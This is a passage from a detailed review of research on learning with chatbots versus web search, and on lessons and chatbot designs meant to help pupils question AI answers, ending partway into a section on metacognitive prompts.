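Even a correct chatbot answer may teach people less than a web search would. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) tested this in *Cognitive ease at a cost* with 91 German university students (average age 22). The students had to advise a friend who was worried about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They used either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to research the question for exactly 20 minutes, then wrote their advice without notes.

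The ChatGPT group found the research less demanding. However, its members mentioned an average of only 1.2 of seven relevant points, such as the danger of inhaling particles from a spray, compared with 1.9 in the Google group. The two groups gave similar advice, with more students in each recommending the sunscreen than advising against it.

Since everyone had the same 20 minutes, the experiment can't show that people stop sooner with a chatbot. The researchers suspect that some ChatGPT users finished well before the end and had to wait. A student with a clear verdict from ChatGPT may also have seen no need to list several reasons. Even so, someone who remembers only one reason will find it harder to defend their advice or revise it later.

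Stadler and colleagues let each tool supply its own information, so the Google group may have come across more of the relevant points. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tried to rule this out in later work. According to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), they ran seven experiments with 10,462 people and found that participants learned less deeply from a chatbot's summary than from web links, even when both contained the same core facts. If this is right, making chatbots more accurate will not solve the problem of shallower learning. Melumad and Yun think people learn more when they have to find and combine the information themselves.

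The participants then wrote advice on the topic for someone else. Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* reports that those who had used a chatbot put in less effort and wrote shorter, less factual and more generic advice. In one experiment, 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on chatbot answers less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025).

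This is the largest body of evidence that chatbots lead to shallower learning, but part of the effect may have come from how much effort participants put into writing their advice, since people who try less will write less even if they know just as much. The participants also had little reason to try hard, unlike a pupil with a test the next day. Their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

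The people who used a chatbot also felt that they had learned less, whereas overconfident users would be expected to feel well informed after reading a fluent summary. They could have kept asking questions for as long as they liked, so they seem to have stopped even though they sensed that they hadn't learned much. In this respect they resemble the French pupils who rated an answer as useless and then moved on.

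### Experiments in which the chatbot did no harm

Several smaller experiments found no clear disadvantage for the chatbot, and some found an advantage. In the study by Divekar and colleagues, two science teachers graded the students' essays without knowing which tool each student had used. The overall scores were about the same. Essays written after using ChatGPT scored somewhat higher for accuracy (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.6), but accuracy was the only one of seven criteria to show a difference, and with 20 students that difference may be due to chance.

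On average, 13% of the text in the essays based on Google searches matched existing sources, compared with 2% in the ChatGPT essays. This difference does not show that the ChatGPT users wrote more independently, because text-matching software can find a sentence copied from a website but will usually miss one that ChatGPT has just composed. Only four of the essays were mostly copied from the students' notes, and three of those were written after learning with ChatGPT.

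Marois and colleagues gave people a surprise memory test about half an hour after the last question. The Google group got 51% right and the chatbot group 43%. This difference isn't statistically reliable, but the groups were small, so the study doesn't show that the tools are equally good for memory. The results are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the chatbot to a disadvantage of more than 15 percentage points.

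In the chatbot group, the 17 people who checked at least one answer on the web got 51% right on the memory test, the same as the Google group. The ten who never checked got 30%. Checking an answer means reading about the subject again, which should help people remember it. But people who bother to check may also be more interested in the questions or better at remembering things. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to check or not check.

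Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?*, included books in their comparison. Over three days, 92 South Korean university students, about 21 years old on average, studied astronomy, sampling and databases. They used a textbook for one subject, Google for another and GPT-4o for the third, for 40 minutes each. The textbooks were PDFs with the search function disabled, which made them slower to use than books often are.

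Students did better on a nine-question test straight after studying if they had used Google or GPT-4o rather than a book. The diagrams they drew of what they had learned contained an average of 24 concepts if they had used GPT-4o and 19 if they had used a book. There was no reliable difference between GPT-4o and Google.

Two weeks later, the students took the test again. Yang and colleagues conclude that books are better for long-term memory, but their results are less clear. They describe the difference between books and GPT-4o as smaller than in the first test. This suggests that students forgot less of what they had read in books, but it doesn't show that they knew more in the end.

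The researchers also watched recordings of 15 students using GPT-4o. The eight with high grades spent more time reading its answers closely and going back to earlier ones. The seven with low grades skimmed and copied more. A student who asks one question and rereads the answer may therefore learn more than one who asks several and skims the replies.

In *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, groups of medical students on 13 courses answered five questions, with each group using one type of source. The ChatGPT groups scored a total of 107 points for agreement with the model answers, ahead of scientific videos (100), Google (97) and research papers (60). The ChatGPT and Google groups gave the same amount of correct additional information. The groups had their sources in front of them as they wrote, so these scores don't measure how much individual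 students remembered.

In the study by Ma and colleagues, students kept their tools for the second task. The ChatGPT group scored 77 points, the Bing group 82 and the group with both tools 87. Only the lead of the group with both tools was statistically significant. The marking put the ChatGPT group at a disadvantage, because one of the four criteria was the quality of the sources and these students couldn't open websites.

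In these experiments, the evidence that people use fewer sources with a chatbot is stronger than the evidence that they understand less. A loss of understanding is most likely when people later have to explain or justify something in their own words, as in the studies by Stadler and colleagues and by Melumad and Yun. It is harder to detect when they only have to recognise the right answer or can still use the tool.

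### Records of real browsing

Browsing records show what people do outside experiments, in which they know that someone is watching and usually have a fixed task. In a 2025 study, the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March of that year. People ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without. They clicked on a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

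These figures fit the idea that a ready-made answer ends a search, but the summary may not have caused the whole difference. Google was more likely to show a summary for long queries and for queries phrased as questions, which a single fact may often settle. A fairer comparison would switch the summary on or off at random for the same queries. Like chat logs, the records don't show whether the people who left were satisfied. Even without a summary, people clicked on a result in fewer than one in six visits, meaning many web searches were already short.

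The available figures for chatbots are self-reported. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (Cho and Lim, 2026) cites a survey on news in 45 countries and regions. In the survey, 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

The gap is large, but its meaning depends on which group the 4% is a share of. Only 10% of the people surveyed used chatbots for news every week. If the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, up to two fifths of these weekly users could be regularly looking at the sources, which would make them fairly diligent. If it is a share only of people who use chatbots for news, hardly any of them do. People may also treat news differently from homework, for which a teacher might ask them to name their sources.

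Clicks are a crude sign of verification. Cho and Lim point out that people can notice a source, or read its title and publisher, without clicking on it. They also mention a participant in another study who checked that an answer had sources but not what the sources contained. A researcher relying on browsing records could therefore mistake a careful reader for a careless one, or the reverse.

### From adults to teenagers

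None of these experiments set out to compare chatbots and web search among pupils under 18. Yang and colleagues list one 15-year-old among their university students, but one student can't represent an age group. The Chinese vocational students, who were 20 on average, are probably the closest to secondary school pupils in age and schooling.

Some of the findings depend more on the tools than on the user, so they are likely to apply to teenagers. A chatbot gives a fifteen-year-old the same kind of single, finished answer it gives an adult, and the answer is just as easy to copy. There is also little reason to expect teenagers to be better than adults at spotting a chatbot's mistakes. Even physics students approved of more than half of the wrong physics answers they received, and most pupils know less about their subjects than those students know about physics.

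The differences may not be the same size for teenagers, because they also depend on how well people can search the web. University students have years of practice in choosing search terms and judging websites. A younger pupil may type "oldest fossils" into Google, open a page about microbes in Australia and learn nothing about rock layers. A chatbot that explains the rule about rock layers in simple words could be an improvement for this pupil, even if it would make a university student lazier. Teenagers might therefore lose less than adults by giving up web search, but they might also be more easily misled when the chatbot is wrong.

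Many pupils use both chatbots and web search, including most of the German pupils whose screens Klar recorded. The experiment by Marois and colleagues probably resembles homework most closely, because participants had both tools and could decide whether to check. Ten of the 27 adults in that experiment never checked.

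## Experiments that teach pupils to question answers

Many people don't check a chatbot's answers even when they easily could, so several research groups have tried to teach pupils to check them. These lessons may make pupils better at telling good answers from poor ones, or may only make them more suspicious of every answer.

### A workshop in a French middle school

Clerc and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop at one French middle school with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 attended the workshop and two days later solved six science problems with a chatbot. The other 40 solved the problems without attending the workshop.

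In the workshop, pupils first learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can still be incomplete or wrong. The class then discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Next, small groups practised on topics unrelated to the later science problems. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. The pupils then tried the prompt and judged the answer. If it fell short, they changed the prompt or continued the conversation.

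The test followed the design of the earlier French study, again with suggested prompts, but pupils had 90 minutes and mostly used GPT-4o mini, a newer model. The results were as follows:

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted underspecified prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted well-specified prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
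| Final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |
| Mean d′ for judging prompts | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The biggest difference is in follow-up questions. Multiplying the first and third rows gives a rough estimate of how often pupils used an underspecified prompt and then asked nothing more. Pupils did this on about 48% of the problems that came with such a prompt if they hadn't taken the workshop (0.667 × 0.721), and on about 21% if they had (0.515 × 0.408).

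Final scores differed much less. The workshop group led by 1.1 points after the researchers converted scores to a 20-point scale. This equals about two thirds of a point on the original 12-point scale, where each problem was worth two points. That is as if two pupils in three had turned one wrong solution into a partly correct one. The difference is statistically significant in the rank-based test that Clerc and colleagues used (p = 0.040), but an ordinary comparison of the two averages gives a 95% range from about −0.2 to 2.4 points on the 20-point scale, which just includes zero.

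The gain may have been small partly because a follow-up question helps only if the pupil knows what to ask. Among workshop pupils who had accepted underspecified prompts, those who asked more follow-up questions scored roughly 5 points higher out of 20 on their solutions. The other group showed no such benefit. The workshop may have taught pupils to ask more useful questions, but stronger pupils may also have been more likely to take its advice.

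Rejecting a suggested prompt could even do harm. Pupils without the workshop scored 4.3 points lower on problems where they replaced a well-specified prompt than when they used it, apparently because they left out details that the task needed. Workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced one. This is a good reason not to simply tell pupils to distrust the prompts they are given.

### Whole classes, absent pupils and a two-day wait

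Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, not at random. The classes may already have differed, for example in how good they were at science, which the researchers didn't measure. The two groups did give similar answers to a questionnaire about ChatGPT beforehand.

Pupils in the same class also tend to resemble each other, so 116 pupils from a few classes provide less information than 116 pupils chosen individually. The published analysis takes account of the fact that each pupil solved several problems, but not of the shared classes. Suppose that 20 pupils per class took part and that 5% of the variation in behaviour was between classes. The standard correction then divides the effective number of pupils by

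1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

This correction would raise the p-value for accepting underspecified prompts from 0.022 to about 0.10, while the p-value for follow-up questions would stay below 0.01. The result for follow-up questions is therefore much more secure than the others.

Absences are another problem. Clerc and colleagues excluded 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of those who attended the workshop, because they missed the test, as well as 19 pupils who didn't finish all six problems. The workshop group had to turn up twice near the end of the school year and the others only once, so the pupils who remained in the workshop group may have been more conscientious.

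However, the absences probably don't explain the whole difference in follow-up questions. Even if none of the 27 absent pupils had asked one, the workshop group's rate would still have been about 44%, compared with 28% in the other group. The workshop group's lead in final scores is less certain, because it would disappear if the absent pupils had averaged 7.2 points, which is low but not impossible.

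The short delay matters more for anyone who wants to use the workshop in schools. Two days later, pupils presumably still remembered what the workshop was about, and the test must have looked familiar because each problem came with a ready-made prompt, like those they had practised checking against a goal. Some may have guessed that they were supposed to find fault with the prompt. A pupil doing homework a month later has no such reminder and usually has to write the first prompt alone.

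The comparison group had no other activity in place of the workshop. Two hours of ordinary practice with a chatbot might have produced part of the effect, and the study can't show how much.

### Four minutes of reading

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned pupils at random but was much smaller. It took place online in October 2024 with 36 Estonian pupils, aged 18 or 19, in their last year of high school.

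All the pupils read a short introduction to ChatGPT. Seventeen read nothing more, and took less than a minute on average. The other 19 read a longer version, which took 4.3 minutes. It explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, described how to write prompts, showed screenshots of invented facts and failed logic, and warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong. The tips at the end included asking the same question several times and checking facts elsewhere.

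The pupils then worked on eight puzzles for grades 7 and 8 from the Kangaroo mathematics competition. A screenshot below each puzzle showed an answer from GPT-4o, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils decided whether to use the answer. If they declined, they chose from four other answers.

Puppart and Aru chose incorrect ChatGPT answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained mistakes a careful reader could find. In one puzzle, pupils had to work out which of several objects was the heaviest. ChatGPT's calculation gave one object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its final answer. In another, four people were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old in some order. ChatGPT's working gave one of them an age of 6, and 21 pupils accepted its final answer.

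Overall, pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 28.5% of the right ones. The two groups compare as follows:

| | Longer text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (wrong answers accepted) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Under-reliance (right answers rejected) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The drop in over-reliance is not statistically significant. Puppart and Aru report a p-value of 0.236, which matches a test for a change in one direction only. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.47. The experiment was also too small to establish that the text has no effect, although the paper's title suggests it has none. The results are compatible with anything from a 27-point drop in over-reliance to a 13-point rise.

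The increase in under-reliance is significant (p = 0.025), but its size is just as uncertain. The researchers also excluded five pupils who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This removed hasty readers from only one group, which may have made that group more careful or more critical than the other for reasons unrelated to the text.

Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually didn't find the right one. They rejected wrong answers 69 times and then solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases, or 32%. Picking one of the four remaining answers at random would have given 25%. Many pupils seem to have noticed that something was wrong but couldn't work out the right answer. When this happens during homework, pupils can ask another question or look elsewhere.

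The pupils in this experiment saw only a screenshot and couldn't ask ChatGPT anything. The study therefore measures whether pupils accept an answer, not when they stop searching. The pupils also couldn't follow the text's advice to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, so the text may be more useful in real conversations than it was here.

Pupils who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (correlation −0.41), but pupils who took longer over its right answers also rejected more of those (0.35). Slower pupils were apparently more inclined to reject any answer, right or wrong, so these correlations are weak grounds for teachers to tell pupils to slow down. The causation may also run the other way, with pupils who had decided to reject an answer spending time solving the puzzle themselves. The longer text didn't make pupils take more time over their decisions.

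### Better judgement or more suspicion

Sensitivity (d′) and acceptance bias (c) make it possible to compare the workshop with the text. If we treat each group as a single judge, the acceptance rates give these scores:

| Group | Good accepted | Poor accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French pupils, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| French pupils, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 0.62 | −0.35 |
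| Estonian pupils, short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Estonian pupils, longer text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |

In both studies, the taught pupils were less ready to accept what they were offered, with c about 0.3 higher. Their d′ was higher after the workshop and lower after the text, but neither difference is statistically reliable. For the workshop, the difference in pupils' individual scores (p = 0.150) is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.6. The comparison between the studies is also rough because the French pupils judged prompts, while the older Estonian pupils judged answers.

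Clerc and colleagues report that the workshop did not affect response bias, which seems to contradict the table. They measured bias with β, which changes little with c when d′ is low. The rates in the table give a β of 0.79 without the workshop and 0.81 with it, but c rose from −0.62 to −0.35, so the workshop pupils probably did become more cautious.

There is better evidence that the workshop improved how pupils judged answers. Pupils in both groups judged answers more accurately after well-specified prompts than after underspecified ones. This difference was larger among pupils who had attended the workshop (p = 0.012), and Clerc and colleagues conclude that these pupils evaluated answers better. However, the researchers inferred the quality of an answer from the type of prompt. A pupil who had learned that vague prompts produce poor answers could have scored well by marking the answer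 down without reading it closely.

How much harm suspicion does depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the Estonian experiment it was right half the time, and pupils decided correctly on 57% of puzzles after the longer text and 62% after the short one. If it had been right nine times out of ten and pupils had behaved the same way, they would have decided correctly on 62% after the longer text and 77% after the short one. This overstates the harm, because pupils would probably reject fewer answers from a more accurate chatbot. But current models would solve most of these puzzles, and a lesson that only makes pupils more suspicious does more harm as models improve.

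Puppart and Aru doubt that the text turned pupils against ChatGPT in general, because pupils would then have rejected more wrong answers too. But those who read the text did reject slightly more wrong answers (51% compared with 44%), and in such a small study a general aversion to ChatGPT could easily have produced the whole pattern.

Practice has an advantage over reading because pupils who predict what a prompt will produce and then try it find out at once whether they were right. Pupils can learn from a text that mistakes occur, but not whether the answer in front of them contains one. *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, by Nieu, Liao and colleagues, describes a module designed around this kind of practice, in which secondary school pupils try out prompts with AI agents in realistic scenarios.

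However, the workshop lasted two hours and the text about four minutes, so the difference in length could matter as much as the method. Nobody seems to have compared pupils who practised with pupils who read for the same length of time. Reading may sometimes be enough. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment with university students in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, though the AI system was simulated.

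In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, to see AI-generated news and comments with no label, a simple label or a detailed one. They tracked the pupils' eye movements and asked them about trust. An AI label applies to accurate and inaccurate texts alike, so unless it prompts pupils to read more carefully, it will probably change how readily they accept a text more than how well they can judge it.

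### Showing pupils the mistakes

Teachers can also let pupils fall for a wrong answer and then reveal the mistake. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, did this with 26 American middle-school girls, only ten of whom had heard of ChatGPT. The girls attended one of two workshops, lasting 45 or 90 minutes, in science and computing programmes they had signed up for.

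In a guessing game, the girls saw screenshots of five ChatGPT answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls marked these three answers as correct 59% of the time. More girls (73%) marked the instructions as correct than either of the other two, partly because the numbered steps looked convincing.

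The multiplication problem shows how much pupils can influence one another. In one workshop, a few girls noticed something odd about ChatGPT's working and did the calculation themselves, and others saw them and joined in. Only 36% of that group thought ChatGPT's answer was correct, compared with 67% in the other workshop, where hardly anyone tried the calculation. Many there had assumed that a computer must be at least as good as a calculator.

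When the researchers revealed the mistakes, the girls, who had trusted ChatGPT, became disillusioned. Earlier they had struggled to name any drawbacks, but now they did so readily. One asked why anybody should trust it with medical questions if it couldn't even multiply.

It is hard to tell from her question whether she was using better judgement or was just more suspicious. She may have formed a more realistic picture of a tool that can fail without warning. But arithmetic was a particular weakness of the language models of the time, and a mistake in a sum is weak evidence of how good a model is at medicine. Solyst and colleagues didn't have the girls judge a new set of answers afterwards, so we don't know whether the girls would have caught more of the wrong ones or just distrusted all of them. The study also had no comparison group.

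Lessons built on particular chatbot mistakes also go out of date. A current chatbot will usually get the multiplication right, and a class that sees this may conclude that its answers don't need questioning.

Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, gave 109 Greek pupils aged 16 an eight-hour course with ChatGPT-5. They searched for information, summarised documents and videos, and had the chatbot make quizzes for them. Some tasks were meant to provoke made-up answers, which the class then discussed. In interviews with 36 of the pupils, many said they now used AI only for subjects they already knew something about, so they could check the answers.

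This rule is more selective than distrusting everything, and it is sensible for a pupil who wants to avoid mistakes. But pupils who follow it give up the chatbot's help with unfamiliar subjects, where they need help most. They also have to judge correctly what they already know. In the first French study, pupils aged 14 and 15 misjudged answers even to problems they had felt very confident about. Sivenas relied on pupils' own accounts of what they did and had no comparison group, so it is uncertain how many of them followed the rule.

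Seeing a chatbot's mistakes doesn't always put pupils off. In an early pilot, high-school pupils worked on demanding tasks with ChatGPT to learn about its limits. According to a summary by Cansu Koyuturk, one of the researchers, they used it better afterwards and felt less negative about it. Seeing the chatbot succeed as well may help. Puppart and Aru reach a similar conclusion from their own results and recommend that lessons cover the tasks a chatbot does reliably as well as its weaknesses.

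### Knowing about errors and checking for them

Most of these studies measure whether pupils accept an answer or ask another question. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues also recorded whether pupils checked answers against other sources. They studied 19 American high-school pupils who were taking a summer course on AI in June 2025. Most were about to enter 11th or 12th grade.

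The pupils did two ten-minute tasks, took a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on chatbots' made-up answers, and then did similar tasks. In the first task, they answered four questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. She announced the tour after the models' training data ended, so a chatbot without web access could not answer reliably. In the second, they took a side in a debate about influencers and looked for ten links to support it. Chatbots sometimes invent links and article titles that look real.

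In the lesson, the pupils learned why such mistakes happen. They tried to find out when different models' training data ended, and learned that a chatbot with web search still makes mistakes, but fewer. The lesson ended with ways to check an answer against other sources.

After the lesson, pupils took many more precautions when they answered questions about current events, but hardly any more when they looked for links. Li and colleagues conclude that pupils who know how to guard against made-up answers don't do so consistently. Many pupils evidently don't need to be told that chatbots make mistakes. All the pupils in this study said before the lesson that chatbots can be wrong, although few could explain why. The Estonian pupils may also have known this already, since those who read the longer text didn't feel they had learned much more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others had.

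The difference between the two tasks may arise because checking takes far more work in the second, and a lesson doesn't reduce that work. For a question about a concert, a pupil only has to choose a tool that searches the web, or look up one fact. A pupil who needs ten links in ten minutes has one minute to find, open and read each page. If this explanation is right, teachers could get pupils to check more by asking for three sources instead of ten.

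The study had 19 pupils and no comparison group, so it can't rule out other explanations. Pupils may have found the second set of questions easier, or taken more care because they had just heard a lesson about it. Eleven other pupils on the course did not take part, and the 19 who did had chosen to spend part of their summer learning about AI.

### Larger trials and later tests

None of these studies tested whether pupils still questioned answers weeks later. Some larger trials from 2026 could fill this gap, but their public registry entries describe the plans and contain no results.

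*Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* (Zeyang Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with the youngest participants, which was planned to include about 3,000 pupils in grades 7 and 8 in China. A computer would randomly choose which classes got a 45-minute lesson from their regular teachers on what AI can and can't do and how to work with it purposefully. The researchers planned to test pupils within 48 hours and again after three months.

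The experiment measures outcomes unusually close to the question-answer cycle, including whether pupils check facts in AI-generated text, look for the reasons behind a direct answer, and give a chatbot the context it needs. Pupils can win school supplies for good performance, which gives them some reason to try. The registration lists 60 classes in one place and 50 in another, where the lesson is also called an "anti-fraud module", so the final design may differ from the description.

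Kubilay and Mumcu (2026), in *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, planned a trial with about 2,500 students aged 16 to 18. The trial doesn't include a lesson, but it could provide a much better estimate of over-reliance than the Estonian study. Four groups receive a correct or an incorrect AI solution, either on request from the start or only after a delay, and a fifth group works without AI. The researchers record whether students entered their own answer before seeing the solution and whether they then changed it, which helps distinguish relying on the AI from already agreeing with it. All students then solve a second problem without AI.

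A third trial has already finished, although its participants were older. In *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, Xiong (2026) randomly assigned 24 classes of second-year students at Chinese vocational colleges, 480 students in total. During four weekly lessons on career decisions, some classes used AI, some used a step-by-step guide to making decisions, some used both and the rest used neither. The guide became shorter each week so that students would learn to work without it. Five days after the final assessment with support, the students took a test without AI or the guide, and they took another one later.

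Xiong registered the trial only after it had ended, so outsiders can't confirm that the main outcomes were fixed in advance. In the classes that used AI alone, 17 of 120 students missed the test of AI advice, compared with 6 of 120 in the classes that also had the guide.

That test is nevertheless a good model for research in schools. Students judge ten pieces of AI advice. Some are correct, while others contain a factual error, ignore a condition of the task or rest on too little information. To pass an item, a student has to respond suitably, reach a sound judgement and, where the item calls for it, explain why. A student who has only learned to distrust AI will fail the items on which the advice is correct.

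## Experiments that change how the chatbot responds

Pupils who have had a lesson or a warning about chatbots still have to remember it when a finished answer appears. Developers can instead change the chatbot's response, for example by giving a hint in place of the answer. If people then ask more questions or accept fewer mistakes, the form of the answer must be part of the reason they accept first answers.

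### Hints in place of answers

The largest such experiment with teenagers took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which *PNAS* published in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives more detail. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 (mostly aged about 14 to 17) attended four 90-minute mathematics lessons. In each lesson, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and marks for both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

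The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chat window much like ChatGPT.

The remaining classes got GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. For each problem, teachers had supplied the solution and a list of common mistakes. The instructions told the model to ask for the pupil's own work first, then give as little help as possible, and never reveal the full solution. In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil hadn't started, the model was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

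The average scores, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades, were as follows:

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the book group during practice but 17% worse in the exam. The size of this harm is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1 to 10 percentage points. An unadjusted comparison gives an exam gap of 3.5 points, or 11%.

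GPT Tutor seems to have prevented this harm, but it didn't help pupils learn more. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as those with only a textbook, but no better in the exam.

GPT Tutor was also more accurate than GPT Base, because its instructions contained the solutions. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes probably don't explain the lower exam scores, though. If they had misled pupils about the method, pupils should have done worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base often got wrong, but the researchers found no reliable sign of this.

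Copying is a better explanation. In the first lesson, pupils pasted in the question or asked for the answer in 67% of their opening messages to GPT Base about a problem, and in the fourth lesson they did so in 62%. GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although pupils should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch.

The researchers' statistical model can also be used to roughly estimate over-reliance. GPT Base users would score 36 points higher than the book group on problems the chatbot always solved correctly, but 9 points lower on problems it always approached wrongly. Some pupils therefore apparently replaced their own correct work with the chatbot's mistakes.

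Pupils sent more messages per problem to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base, and spent 13% more time with it. By the fourth lesson, they most often opened a conversation with GPT Tutor by proposing an answer (24%). Their behaviour did change, but they had no finished answer to accept, so they had to continue or give up. The trial doesn't show that they became more willing to question answers they were given.

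### What the pupils thought they had learned

After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked pupils how much they had learned and how well they had done. Pupils who had used GPT Base did worse in the exam than the book group but didn't rate themselves lower on either question. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than the book group rated its own, although the two groups' scores were about the same.

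Pupils who used either chatbot therefore had too favourable a view of their performance compared with the book group. They chose from descriptions such as "above average", so the survey can't show how far their estimates were from their scores. Still, even pupils who can't copy answers can feel well prepared after working through problems with hints, because the hints make it hard to tell how much of the work was their own.

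### One answer in four forms

An experiment can also keep the chatbot's answer the same and change only what accompanies it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta gave one answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

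In the table, d′ and c treat all the participants as a single judge, as in the comparison of the French and Estonian lessons.

| Form of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Wanted to ask a follow-up question (after right / wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 71% / 65% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 28% / 28% |
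| With sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 34% / 47% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 13% / 26% |

Two of the d′ scores are negative because people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

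An explanation mainly made people readier to accept the answer, with c about 0.25 lower with or without sources. It also more than halved the share who wanted to ask anything further. Part of this drop is reasonable, because people who read a bare "no" will want to ask why, and an explanation tells them. But the drop was about as large when Theta was wrong.

Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 when there was no explanation and by about 0.3 when there was one. They also made people more likely to want to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer than after a right one. People wrote down the question they would like to ask but couldn't send it, so fewer might have asked one in a real conversation.

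Explanations and sources both made people more confident. On a seven-point scale, average confidence rose from 4.6 with the answer alone to 5.8 with an explanation and sources when the answer was right, and from 4.9 to 5.6 when it was wrong. Sources can therefore improve people's choices but still leave them too sure of their mistakes.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked chose correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Those who clicked also took about twice as long over each question, and may have been more careful people to begin with. The links all led to real and relevant pages, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources.

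There are still good reasons for chatbots to explain their answers. People rated the justification of answers without explanations below 3 out of 7. Compared with sources alone, adding an explanation led to 6.5 more correct choices per 100 when Theta was right and 8.7 fewer when it was wrong. Adding an explanation therefore leads to more correct choices overall if the chatbot is right more than 57% of the time (8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7) = 0.57). Current chatbots are right much more often than this on most school questions. Pupils also need the explanation to learn anything from the answer.

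### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a careful reader could have rejected those answers without opening a link. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted the answers with contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong answers.

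Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Even if the contradictions explain the whole difference, most people either missed them or accepted the answer anyway. Similarly, more than half of the Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19 accepted an answer that gave an object a negative weight.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for the reader. This might help more than a general warning, because it would raise doubts only about particular answers. But it can't help when an answer is consistent and wrong, or correct but too vague for the task.

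### Questions that interrupt a search

In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) put questions next to the chatbot's answers without changing the answers themselves. They gave 40 university students aged 18 to 29 up to 25 minutes to research how advances in AI affect education. The students used only Perplexity and took notes for an imaginary essay.

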